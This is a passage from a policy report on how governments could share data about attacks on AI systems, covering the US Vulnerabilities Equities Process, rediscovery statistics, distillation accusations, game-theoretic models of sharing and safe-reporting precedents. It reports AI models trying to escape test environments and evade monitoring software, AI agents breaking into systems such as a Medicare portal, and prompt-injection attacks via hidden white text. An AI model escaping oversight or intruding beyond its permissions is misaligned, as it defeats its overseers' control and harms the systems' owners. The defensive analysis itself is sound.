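Some researchers disagreed with this caution at the time. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT‑2 to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe answered this kind of argument by saying that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, many of whom have less talent and computing power than the most capable ones.

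A bigger difficulty is that they were writing about harm done with AI, such as faked voices, not about attacks on AI systems. Their conclusion applies to downloaded models, which may never get a fix. It applies less well to hosted models because, in their framework, central control of a fix favours disclosure.

They also left out every benefit of publishing other than security, and said that their framework should be only one input to a decision. This omission matters a great deal for attack counts, which are mostly used for budgets and accountability. Their most useful advice here is to judge a disclosure as if everyone in the field were going to make the same one. A single country's monthly figure might do no harm, but if every country published one, an attacker could break down any pooled total by country.

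### Two government statistics

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which newly discovered software vulnerabilities to disclose and which to keep for the government's own use. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new and 10 had come up for review in earlier years. It is unknown how many the vendors went on to patch, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that number.

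The figure counts the government's own decisions, so an unknown detection rate doesn't distort it. A foreign spy could learn from it that the United States had kept at least ten vulnerabilities for a time before disclosing them, but not which products they were in, how long the government had kept them, or how many others it still has.

The public couldn't tell how many vulnerabilities the government kept secret, either. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the government had previously claimed to disclose more than 90% of the vulnerabilities it reviewed. If that held in 2023, it kept no more than about four secret. Outsiders can't check, because the government's report doesn't give the number reviewed, and vulnerabilities that agencies buy under a non-disclosure agreement skip the review. The law requires figures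 going back to 2018, but only those for 2023 were public when Zero Day wrote, so there was no trend to examine. Publishing the number reviewed seems unlikely to have helped anyone break into a computer, though it might have given foreign governments a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities American agencies find.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes broader figures. It received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It gave support in 337 cases, of which 80 were nationally significant. These figures cover every kind of target across the whole country for a year, so an attacker who made 100 attempts could learn very little from them, and a minister would learn nothing about attacks on AI systems.

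The 1,831 reports are also a poor measure of how dangerous the year was. The centre's Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that an attacker might have got into their systems, more than four times the number of reports the centre received. Some of those warnings must have been false alarms, but many real attacks were presumably never counted. Enrolment in the service rose by 52%, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, so more victims will learn of attacks, which could by itself raise the number of reports. The 80 serious cases are probably a better basis for a trend, because an attack that stops a hospital or a car factory is hard to overlook.

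Even a simple count can be misreported. In June 2026 the centre's head, Richard Horne, gave a lecture on attacks against critical infrastructure. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reported that the centre had managed over 200 incidents in the 12 months to May, about 75% of them linked to hostile states, or roughly 12 or 13 state-linked incidents a month. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) covered the same remarks, but its headline works out at 40 a month, perhaps because someone read "to May" as "from January to May". Any sentence that gives a published count should also give its period and definition.

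### Counting distillation

Anthropic gave much more detail in February 2026 when it accused three Chinese companies of hostile distillation. It counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic's three campaigns could also be counted as 24,000 attacks or 16 million attacks. Google had reported an attack on its Gemini model that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Google was describing one attack and Anthropic three campaigns, and each company can count only what it noticed, so the figures don't show that Claude was targeted 160 times as often as Gemini.

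The separate figures repeat the problem of the 100 documents on a much larger scale. MiniMax knows how many requests it sent. If the true number were 20 million (an invented figure), it could conclude that Anthropic had missed about 7 million of them or failed to trace them to MiniMax. If Anthropic had published only the combined total, DeepSeek could not have worked out how many of its own requests had been detected, because its share was under 1%. Pooling would have protected Anthropic much less against MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the total.

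The details Anthropic published alongside the numbers were probably more revealing. It said it had noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing across DeepSeek's accounts, and that technical details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also printed an approximate example of a typical prompt. Future distillers can use different payment methods and vary their timing. But other AI companies could look for the same signs in their own logs, and the accused companies already knew which of their accounts Anthropic had closed. In Swire's terms, Anthropic made public information that helped both attackers and defenders.

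Swire later distinguished security motives for disclosure from competitive ones in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Anthropic plausibly had both. It competes with the companies it accused, and it used the figures to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It also chose what to count, though none of this makes the figures false.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six companies: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies said that the companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one) across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. These figures are so broad that none of the six could use them to work out how much of its own activity the agencies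 had seen, and nobody else could use them to check the accusation.

The rest of the advisory was more specific. It listed which American models each company had targeted (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*) and for what purposes, such as improving a model's mathematics (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). A list like this can reveal as much as a count. A company that had also been distilling a model the advisory didn't link to it might conclude that nobody had noticed, though it couldn't be sure, because the agencies may have left something out on purpose.

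The advisory also described indicators and methods and matched them to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. For example, it told AI companies to look for accounts whose use was out of proportion to their subscription. These details make the advisory far more useful to a foreign AI company than the published passages of the State Department's April cable, but they also show distillers what to avoid.

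The agencies advised companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and publishing this advice may make it more effective. A distiller who knows about it has reason to doubt every answer it collected, including the unaltered ones. RTTNews' *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agencies also suggested switching suspected attackers to weaker models, and that officials admitted such measures could affect legitimate users.

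### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

Another round number from that month had little to do with attacks on AI systems. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. For instance, models had tried to escape from test environments or get around the software that monitors them.

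The figure came from unnamed sources. It combined tests with real-world events and successful attempts with failed ones. In some of the tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) mentioned the unnamed sources, the safety testing and the lack of known harm. However, its headline described "AI companies" as announcing "rogue bot incidents", when neither company had published the number.

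An attacker could infer almost nothing from a total with no clear period and no common definition of an attack. The public couldn't infer much either, because the total depends on how many tests the companies choose to run. Anthropic's published test results show that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents with no outside attacker.

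The 1.5% is more informative than the tens of thousands because Anthropic knew how many tests it had run. Governments could publish similar rates for staged attacks on the commercial models they use. If a government tested the model alone, without its own filters and monitoring, the rate would reveal little that an attacker couldn't learn by renting the same model and testing it. Governments should keep the success rate secret for a targeting system that outsiders can't rent.

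## Why governments withhold attack data

Some attack data should stay secret, such as how often a trick fools a targeting system. But governments also withhold reports that would greatly help an ally and endanger almost no one. They may want to use the reported vulnerability themselves, protect a source, hide a weakness in a weapon, shield a national company or avoid a leak. They may also leave the reporting to other countries. Some of the assumptions behind these motives are weaker than they seem.

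### Keeping a vulnerability for offensive use

Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers through zero-days, which are vulnerabilities without a public fix. If an agency tells an ally about one, the ally will want the software's maker to repair it, and the repair will also reach the people the agency is spying on. The argument for keeping quiet has three premises:

1. The vulnerability gives the agency access that it could not easily get in another way.
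2. Nobody else will find the vulnerability while the agency keeps it.
3. If somebody does find it, the damage to the agency's own country and its allies will be smaller than the value of the access.

For ordinary software, the access is probably not hard to replace. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, concluded that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. An agency that discloses one can therefore usually find another. But if zero-days are that plentiful, criminals can usually find another too, so each fix gives users only modest protection, which also weakens the case for disclosure.

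The likely damage from withholding an attack depends on who else uses the product. Suppose an agency keeps secret a prompt that takes over a commercial assistant, and its own country's ministries use the same assistant. The agency is then risking the ministries' data on the assumption that nobody else will find the prompt.

### How the United States decides

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it developed in 2008 and 2009, to decide whether to disclose or withhold software vulnerabilities. ("Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies.) It published a full charter only in November 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had released hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA).

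The review board has representatives from ten US government bodies and none from allied governments. The ten are the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI and the NSA take part through their parent departments, and the NSA runs the secretariat.

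An agency that finds a vulnerability tells the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The secretariat informs the other members within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If an objector and the finder can't agree within another seven business days, the board considers the matter and votes if necessary. After a decision to disclose, the finder should normally tell the software's maker within seven business days.

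The charter lists four groups of questions. The defensive questions cover how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find and exploit the vulnerability, how much harm that would do, and whether a fix is possible. Another group covers how valuable the vulnerability is for spying, policing or military operations. The other two cover how the government's relations with industry and with other countries would be affected if its knowledge of the vulnerability came out.

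Under the charter, an agreement with a company or a foreign partner can restrict disclosure, so an ally that gives the NSA a vulnerability under originator control may be able to stop the agency from telling the software's maker. The charter also excludes badly configured devices, misuse of a product's normal features, and the discovery that a product was designed without security features.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cites Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who argued that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is "ill-equipped" to weigh such technical and operational dilemmas. It also points out that if others rarely rediscover vulnerabilities and the vulnerabilities last a long time, a board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stock. Yet the government has claimed to disclose more than 90% of the vulnerabilities it reviews. Perhaps most of the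 ones it disclosed were of little use for spying.

### Does the process cover AI models?

The charter covers a bug in the software that runs a model, which is an ordinary software vulnerability. It is less clear whether it covers prompt injection. The charter defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The white text that redirected the defence ministry's generator parts damaged the integrity of an order database, so it seems to fit. But an agency that wanted to keep the technique secret could argue that the attacker had only misused a normal feature, since the assistant is meant to read documents and follow instructions.

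The charter also applies only to vulnerabilities that are newly discovered and not publicly known. Prompt injection is publicly known as a general technique, but a particular wording that works on a particular model may be new. The charter predates today's language models and doesn't settle whether the vulnerability is the technique or the wording.

Even a favourable reading would not help other governments much. The process decides whether to tell a model's maker about a vulnerability, and the maker may be unable to fix copies that people have already downloaded. It does not cover attacks, so if the NSA watched a foreign service manipulate an ally's AI logistics assistant, the process would not require the NSA to tell the ally.

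### Does a kept vulnerability stay secret?

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often a second party finds a vulnerability that someone already knows about.

For their RAND study, Ablon and Bogart got records of 207 exploits (working attack programs) from a private research group they call BUSBY. BUSBY's members sell to governments, among others, so its stock may resemble an intelligence agency's. To estimate how long exploits survive, they used the 127 that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or publicly known.

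Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Leaving them out would have made exploits look shorter-lived than they are. The researchers instead used Kaplan–Meier estimation, a method from medical statistics that counts each exploit for as long as they could observe it. Half of the exploits stayed secret for at least 5.07 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for at least nine and a half years. The average of 6.9 years is less certain because the researchers had to assume a shape for the part of the survival curve they could not observe.

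They also calculated what share of a stock of vulnerabilities others find and make public. The median was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year, while over the full 14 years it was 40%. No characteristic they tested, such as the type of vulnerability or the operating system, reliably predicted a long life. An agency therefore can't easily tell which vulnerabilities are safest to keep, although a larger sample might have revealed a pattern.

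*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities in four widely used products, nearly all of high or critical severity. It counted a vulnerability as rediscovered when two different parties reported it, usually before the public had a fix. One of the parties could be the software's maker.

| Product | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
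| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Rediscovery was often quick. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of it happened within a month of the first report.

These are the revised figures from October 2017. The July version mistakenly counted some duplicates generated by Google's testing software. It also suggested that rediscovery of vulnerabilities kept by the US government might explain up to one-third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The revision omits that calculation because nobody outside the government knows how its vulnerabilities differ from ordinary ones.

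The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. The RAND study used vulnerabilities that BUSBY chose because they were useful for breaking into computers, while the Harvard study used whatever people reported to the software makers. About 60% of the RAND exploits attacked closed-source software, whose code outsiders can't read, whereas the Harvard products were open source. The RAND study also looked only for overlap between one private stock and public knowledge, while the Harvard study counted a match between any two reporters.

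Both methods can miss cases where two parties found the same vulnerability. If a Russian agency had found one of BUSBY's vulnerabilities and kept it, the RAND study would have counted it as secret. The Harvard study excluded rediscoveries made after a fix was public, and relied on records that were sometimes incomplete. For example, two parties discovered Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one. The counts could also be too high, because researchers watch where others are finding bugs, so some of the matches may not have been independent.

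If an agency has one vulnerability and plans to use it next month, assuming that nobody else will find it seems reasonable under either estimate. The assumption seems much weaker if the agency keeps several. If it keeps ten and each has a 5.76% chance of becoming public within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 45%, assuming the discoveries are independent. If each has a 12.7% chance, the figure rises to about 74%.

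### What AI does to the premise

An attack that transfers between models is harder to keep secret, because people studying other models may find it too. Longpre and colleagues describe "universal flaws", which can affect many general-purpose AI systems, and complain that people sometimes post jailbreaks irresponsibly on social media. If a prompt works on five companies' models, and each model has an independent 10% chance per year of being tested by someone who finds the prompt, the chance that somebody finds it within a year is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

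Other attacks on AI may be easier to keep secret. Few people can test a military classifier, so a marking that fools it could stay hidden for years. A backdoor with a long random trigger might never be found by accident. A secret prompt for a hosted model may stop working before anyone else finds it, because the company keeps changing the model. Exploits for ordinary software can also stop working when programmers change the code. Several researchers told Ablon and Bogart that they had lost most of their exploits this way, and fewer because another researcher had found the vulnerability. In BUSBY's stock, however, others had found and publicly reported the vulnerabilities behind a third of the exploits, while rewritten code had disabled only a tenth.

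AI also makes it easier to find vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit developers and public researchers found few of the same vulnerabilities partly because they used different techniques. Some searched by hand, while others used fuzzing, which feeds a program junk data until it crashes. That difference shrinks when both groups use the same AI model. Herr and colleagues had already noted that malicious actors are more likely to obtain a tool that is widely available.

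In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan ran an experiment that comes close to a direct test of rediscovery. He tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find a vulnerability he had already found in part of the Linux operating system. Given about 3,300 lines of relevant code, the model found it in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of finding it at least once. Given roughly 12,000 lines, the model found it only once in 100 runs, but it also found a similar vulnerability that Heelan hadn't known about. The model raised many false alarms, so someone without Heelan's skill might not have recognised the correct answers.

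Two months later Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep, together with intelligence about attackers' plans, had helped it find a vulnerability in the database software SQLite that only attackers had known about. Google published few details, but an agency that keeps a secret stock of vulnerabilities has to fear this kind of discovery. In July 2026 OpenAI's models found the Artifactory flaw on their way to Hugging Face without anyone pointing them to it.

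These are individual cases, and neither 2017 study has an obvious follow-up that measures rediscovery with current AI tools. Still, the cases suggest that the old rates are too low for software that many people now scan with AI. A board that still relied on the RAND figure of 5.76% would probably keep too many vulnerabilities secret.

### Sources, weapons, companies and leaks

A government may withhold a report because it would reveal how the government learned of the attack. This reason is strong when the government knows only because it has broken into the attacker's computers. It is weaker when a tear-line version, which leaves out the details that would expose the source, would be just as useful, or when the evidence came from a company's logs and there is no secret source to protect. An ally can't check which case applies, so a government can also use source protection as an excuse.

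Hiding a military weakness makes sense if the enemy doesn't know about it and there is no quick fix. But if the enemy has already exploited the weakness, secrecy may mainly keep the information from allies. An ally whose aircraft use the same classifier would go into battle with a fault that the enemy understands better than the ally does. Officials may also prefer secrecy because they bought the system and would have to explain its failure. Outsiders can't easily tell this motive from a real concern for security.

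A government that withholds attack data to protect a domestic AI company assumes that foreign customers would leave if they heard about an attack, and that the company would stop cooperating if officials shared the news. The second worry is worth taking seriously because, as Thurnherr explains, an AI institute that can't compel disclosure may not know what to ask for, so it depends on what companies volunteer. But many of the people left unprotected are the company's foreign customers. If they later learn that the company and its government both knew about the attack, they will have a stronger reason to leave than the attack itself gave them.

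Governments fear leaks even of reports that contain no working attack. Thurnherr observes that leaked test results could lead hostile actors to pursue research they would not otherwise have considered promising. A bare statement that a certain model is easy to poison could have the same effect.

But secrets also leak from the government that keeps them. In 2017 criminals and states used a vulnerability the NSA had kept secret until a group called the Shadow Brokers released it. One of the attacks was the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A government deciding whether to share a report should therefore weigh the risk that an ally leaks it against the risk that the vulnerability leaks anyway while the ally is unprotected.

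### Waiting for others to report

A government with no secrets to protect may still choose not to report an attack, because writing a good report takes staff and testing, and most of the benefit goes to others. A simple game-theory model shows when this stops governments from sharing.

Suppose two governments each have a report that would help the other. Sending it costs the sender c and gives the receiver a benefit b, which is larger than c. With c = 4 and b = 10, the first government's payoffs are:

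| | The other shares | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **It shares** | 6 | −4 |
| **It withholds** | 10 | 0 |

Each government gets 4 more by withholding its attack data than by sharing it, whatever the other does. If they face this choice only once, both withhold and get 0, although each would have got 6 if both had shared.

Now suppose that they meet repeatedly, and that each will share until the other withholds, and never again after that. Let δ be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. It is below 1 because governments care more about the present and because the relationship may end. Sharing forever is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ). Withholding brings b once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good if

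(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, or δ ≥ c/b.

Suppose two governments repeatedly decide whether to share attack data, and each loses 4 units by sharing and gains 10 when the other shares. Sharing can last only if each government values the next round at least 0.4 times as much as the current one, which is easy for allies. If sharing loses each of them 9 units instead, the required weight rises to 0.9, and a minister who expects to lose office next year may not care that much about the future. Even when both governments value the future enough, they will keep withholding if neither expects the other to share.

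### When silence looks like "no attack"

The threat to stop sharing works only if each government can tell when the other has withheld something, and with attacks on AI systems it usually can't. When no report arrives, the other government may have withheld one, suffered no attack, or failed to notice an attack. Outsiders still can't tell whether the US government withheld a warning about the Medicare portal or had none to give.

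Suppose an honest partner has something to report in 30% of months, independently from month to month. A government initially thinks its partner is equally likely to be honest or to be withholding everything. After one silent month, the probability that the partner is withholding rises only from 50% to 59%. It takes six silent months to reach 89%. A partner that sends minor reports and withholds the important ones would be even harder to catch.

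If a government ended the exchange whenever its partner reported no attacks, it would soon punish a partner that had none to report, but always overlooking the lack of reports would let the partner withhold data without consequence.

The required weight on the future shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of rounds in which a government has a report, and d the chance that the other side finds out if it withholds one. Withholding now saves c. With probability d, it also ends an exchange worth q(b − c) on average in each later round. Sharing is then worthwhile if

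δ ≥ c / (c + qd(b − c)).

When q and d are both 1, the threshold is c/b, as in the earlier condition. With q = 0.3 and d = 0.2, it rises from 0.4 to about 0.92 when c is 4, and from 0.9 to about 0.99 when c is 9. Part of the increase comes from reports being rare, since the threshold for c = 4 would still be 0.69 if the other side always found out.

These numbers are harder to reach when rounds are longer. Allies who exchange reports every month and expect to work together for decades might well reach 0.92, but two governments that deal with each other once a year probably wouldn't. Exposing withheld reports more often would help both pairs.

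### What economists found about companies

Economists studied the same problem after the US government began encouraging companies to set up centres for sharing security information. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, a 2003 paper by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, models two companies that each benefit from part of what the other spends on security. Suppose each would spend 100 without sharing, and sharing gives each as much extra protection as raising its own spending by a fifth of the other's. Each could then get the same protection by spending about 83.

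In one model of information sharing between companies, those that share spend less on security but can still end up better protected. However, each company would rather receive information than send it. Without some incentive to share, companies break their agreements to share, and the industry spends too little on security.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, companies compete for customers, and better security attracts more demand. Sharing information and investing in security each give a company more reason to do the other. Sharing is also more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes, even though close competitors might be expected to have the most to hide.

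That result is encouraging for AI developers, whose models are often close substitutes, though there is little sign of such sharing yet. It is harder to apply to governments, which don't set prices or win customers from one another. Companies in both models may free-ride, but neither model includes the offensive motive of keeping a vulnerability secret in order to break into a partner's computers. The free-riding result of Gordon and colleagues seems safer to apply to governments, because it requires only that sharing burden the sender and benefit someone else.

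### What happens to countries that report outbreaks

Governments have much longer experience of reporting disease than of reporting attacks on AI systems. The International Health Regulations require a country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the country to confirm them. Other countries may impose extra travel restrictions, but these should not be stricter than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. No court or fine enforces this limit.

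South Africa reported a new variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Two days later the WHO named it Omicron, and Britain banned flights from South Africa and five nearby countries. The United States soon barred most travellers from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry said that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached the Netherlands before South Africa's report, but South Africa suffered for announcing it first.

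In the sharing game, a penalty like this raises c, the sender's loss from reporting. If c is 4 and a travel ban adds 5, the weight the sender must put on the future rises from 0.4 to 0.9. If the ban adds more than 6, c exceeds b and no weight is enough to make reporting worthwhile. A government that reports an attack on its national AI model could face a similar penalty if foreign ministries stopped buying the model.

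South Africa reported the Omicron variant quickly, even though other countries had faced travel bans earlier in the pandemic, and it was then hit with bans itself. The case shows that countries can be penalised for disclosing an outbreak, but not that fear of a penalty makes them hide one. China concealed the scale of SARS in early 2003, for reasons that included domestic politics as well as trade. It is hard to know how often fear of a penalty leads a country to hide an outbreak, because successfully hidden outbreaks don't appear in the statistics.

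Attacks on AI differ from disease outbreaks in several ways that affect whether governments report them. An outbreak is hard to hide for long because it fills hospitals and travellers carry it to countries that test for it, whereas a poisoned model may give slightly wrong answers for years without anyone noticing. Travel bans penalise the place where an outbreak occurs, but an attack report often concerns a product that people use everywhere, so much of the penalty would fall on a company. Governments may also keep an attack method secret so that they can use it, which health ministries rarely have reason to do with a virus. Attackers can also read a report and change their methods in response.

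## Arrangements that could make sharing safer

Other countries may punish a government for reporting an attack, as they punished South Africa for reporting Omicron. The report may also leak or expose a weakness, and the government may get nothing in return. Pilots, nuclear regulators and antivirus companies have faced similar problems, and governments could copy some of their remedies.

### Protecting those who report

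On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report near misses, but many were reluctant because the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) instead.

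A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a form. Analysts may call for details. They then date-stamp the strip of the form with the pilot's name, return it to the pilot, and remove other identifying details before adding the report to a database. If the FAA later discovers the mistake independently, the pilot can show the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, made the mistake unintentionally and has had no violation in the past five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

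NASA has received more than two million reports, so pilots evidently trust the bargain. The number doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. The reports also don't show how often a mistake happens, because pilots choose what to send.

A similar incentive could encourage AI companies to report sooner. CNA reported that they often disclosed break-ins by their agents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August and wrote to the Australian government on 10 September. A ten-day rule would have given it a reason to write by 22 August. However, an exact copy of ASRS might not have covered the case, because unauthorised access to a computer is often a crime. An AI version would have to cover break-ins that nobody at the company intended.

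ASRS needs both a recipient that can't punish the pilot and a promise not to punish from the agency that can. Such a promise is harder to secure among governments because no higher authority can enforce it. The health regulations discouraged excessive travel bans, but countries imposed them on South Africa anyway. Governments might be more likely to keep a narrower promise whose breach would be easy to notice. For example, members could agree not to cancel a contract for an AI model solely because its home government had reported an attack on it in the previous 90 days.

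Even an imperfect promise would help. In the sharing game, a penalty of 5 on top of a loss of 4 raised the weight a government must put on the future from 0.4 to 0.9. A promise that removed four-fifths of the penalty would lower it to 0.5.

### Removing the sender's name

A pilot's report is anonymous partly because there are so many pilots. There are only about 200 governments, and far fewer use any particular AI model. If a report describes a defence ministry that uses a certain AI model to order generator parts, and only four members of the arrangement fit that description, removing the ministry's name does little to hide its identity.

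A clearinghouse would therefore have to blur other details too, writing "a government body" for the ministry and "a delivery" for the generator parts. It could also wait for several similar reports and merge them, though members would then get the warning later. And it could give each report a numbered mailbox, so readers could send questions without learning the sender's identity.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs two databases through which states share embarrassing information. One, operated jointly with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, collects reports of unusual events at nuclear power plants. A national coordinator describes what happened, why, and what others could learn. Only people in the participating countries' nuclear organisations can read the full reports, and the public gets summaries that generally leave out the plant's name.

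The other is the Incident and Trafficking Database, which the IAEA set up in 1995 to record cases of lost, stolen or smuggled nuclear and other radioactive material. About 145 states take part, including the United States, Russia and China, and they have confirmed more than 4,000 incidents. If a newspaper reports a theft, the agency can ask the state concerned whether it happened. The agency publishes totals and trends, but not a list of which country lost what.

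Rivals have taken part in these databases for decades, which is encouraging. But both databases mainly hide details from the public, and other members can usually see which country a report came from. They are therefore better precedents for a closed group that publishes anonymous summaries than for a clearinghouse that hides its members from each other. Reports of attacks on AI systems can also be riskier to share, because readers can copy a working prompt, while a report of a stolen radioactive source doesn't help them steal another.

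The clearinghouse would be worth attacking because it would hold many countries' reports. NASA's practice of returning the reporter's name would also help here, because the clearinghouse would no longer hold names that an attacker could steal.

### Making members contribute

Most sector sharing centres charge their members a fee, often based on the company's size. The fee pays for staff but doesn't require anyone to report an attack. The American indicator feed, AIS, is free and sets no quota for contributions, and in 2024 a single company supplied most of its contents. This suggests that open access attracts many more readers than contributors, but AIS members also had other reasons for not contributing.

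The best examples of contribution rules come from security companies. VirusTotal, a website owned by Google, runs suspicious files through dozens of antivirus programs. Some companies used the results in their own products without contributing a scanner. In May 2016 VirusTotal announced that only companies that contributed one would keep receiving the other scanners' results. CrowdStrike was among the companies that then added a scanner.

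The early rules of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, required each member to share at least 1,000 new samples of malicious software a day. The Alliance later gave credit for context as well, which makes sense because a quota based only on volume rewards members for sending junk.

Neither case proves that a quota would work for governments. Security companies find new malicious software every day, but a small country may go months without noticing an attack on an AI system. The clearinghouse can't tell whether that country is withholding reports or has none to share, so a quota would punish some honest members.

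Giving credit for tests as well as for reports of attacks would be fairer. A government with no attack to report could test its own systems against attacks that other members have reported, then share the number of successes, the model version and its definition of success. The ministry that reported an attack needs this information anyway, and a government can't use a lack of attacks as an excuse for not contributing. The tester could invent its results, but other members that use the same model could repeat the test.

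Giving members access in proportion to what they contribute would also mean that the countries with the weakest defences get the least help. It would be better to send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve the test results and harmless attack texts for members that contribute. A government that had contributed nothing would then still be warned, for example, that a clerk should approve changes of address.

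### Small circles that widen

A government can limit leaks by telling a few recipients first and more later. Microsoft similarly gives selected security companies details of vulnerabilities before it publishes the fixes, so that they can prepare their products to detect attacks. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company from this program for leaking such information. In 2025, after attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, it investigated whether details had leaked again. It then stopped giving working attack code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those companies would get a written description at the same time as the public fix.

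Who should receive shared information depends on the law in a recipient's country as well as on the recipient's honesty. Microsoft could also give a member partial access by changing what the member received and when.

Delaying wider sharing can reduce the chance that a report leaks before the vulnerability is fixed. Suppose 50 governments each have a 0.1% chance of leaking a report in any week, and the vulnerability takes four weeks to fix. If all 50 get the report at once, the chance of a leak before the fix is about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If five allies get it for the first three weeks and the other 45 join them for the last week, the chance falls to about 6% (1 − 0.999⁶⁵).

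The disadvantage is that 45 governments spend three weeks without the report. A short warning on the first day would help them if they can act without knowing the details, for example by adding an approval step.

Many flaws in AI models never get a complete fix, so a rule that a report can be shared more widely only "after the fix" could keep it within a small group forever. The members should set dates in advance. They might send the report to close allies on the first day, to all members after 30 days, and to the public after 90. The originator could ask for more time but would have to give a reason. A report about markings that hide trucks from a targeting system would probably qualify for a long extension, while one about white text in a packing list would not.

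### Adding up attacks without revealing them

Three countries might want to know how many attacks on AI systems they recorded in total last year without showing each other their own counts. They could each give their count to a clearinghouse they all trust. If they don't trust anyone that much, they can use **additive secret sharing**, in which each country splits its count into random-looking pieces that are meaningless on their own.

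Let the true counts be 12 for country A, 30 for B and 7 for C. The countries agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so 1,012 becomes 12. (Mathematicians call this arithmetic modulo 1,000. The 1,000 just has to be larger than any possible total.)

Country A picks two random numbers from 0 to 999, say 417 and 802. It then chooses a third number, 793, so that the three add up to 2,012, which becomes 12. It keeps 417, sends 802 to B and sends 793 to C. The others do the same with their own counts:

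| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 417 | 802 | 793 | 12 |
| From B | 655 | 91 | 284 | 30 |
| From C | 238 | 930 | 839 | 7 |
| Sum, last three digits | 310 | 823 | 916 | |

Each country adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The three results, 310, 823 and 916, add up to 2,049, which becomes 49. That is the true total, because the countries added the same pieces in a different order.

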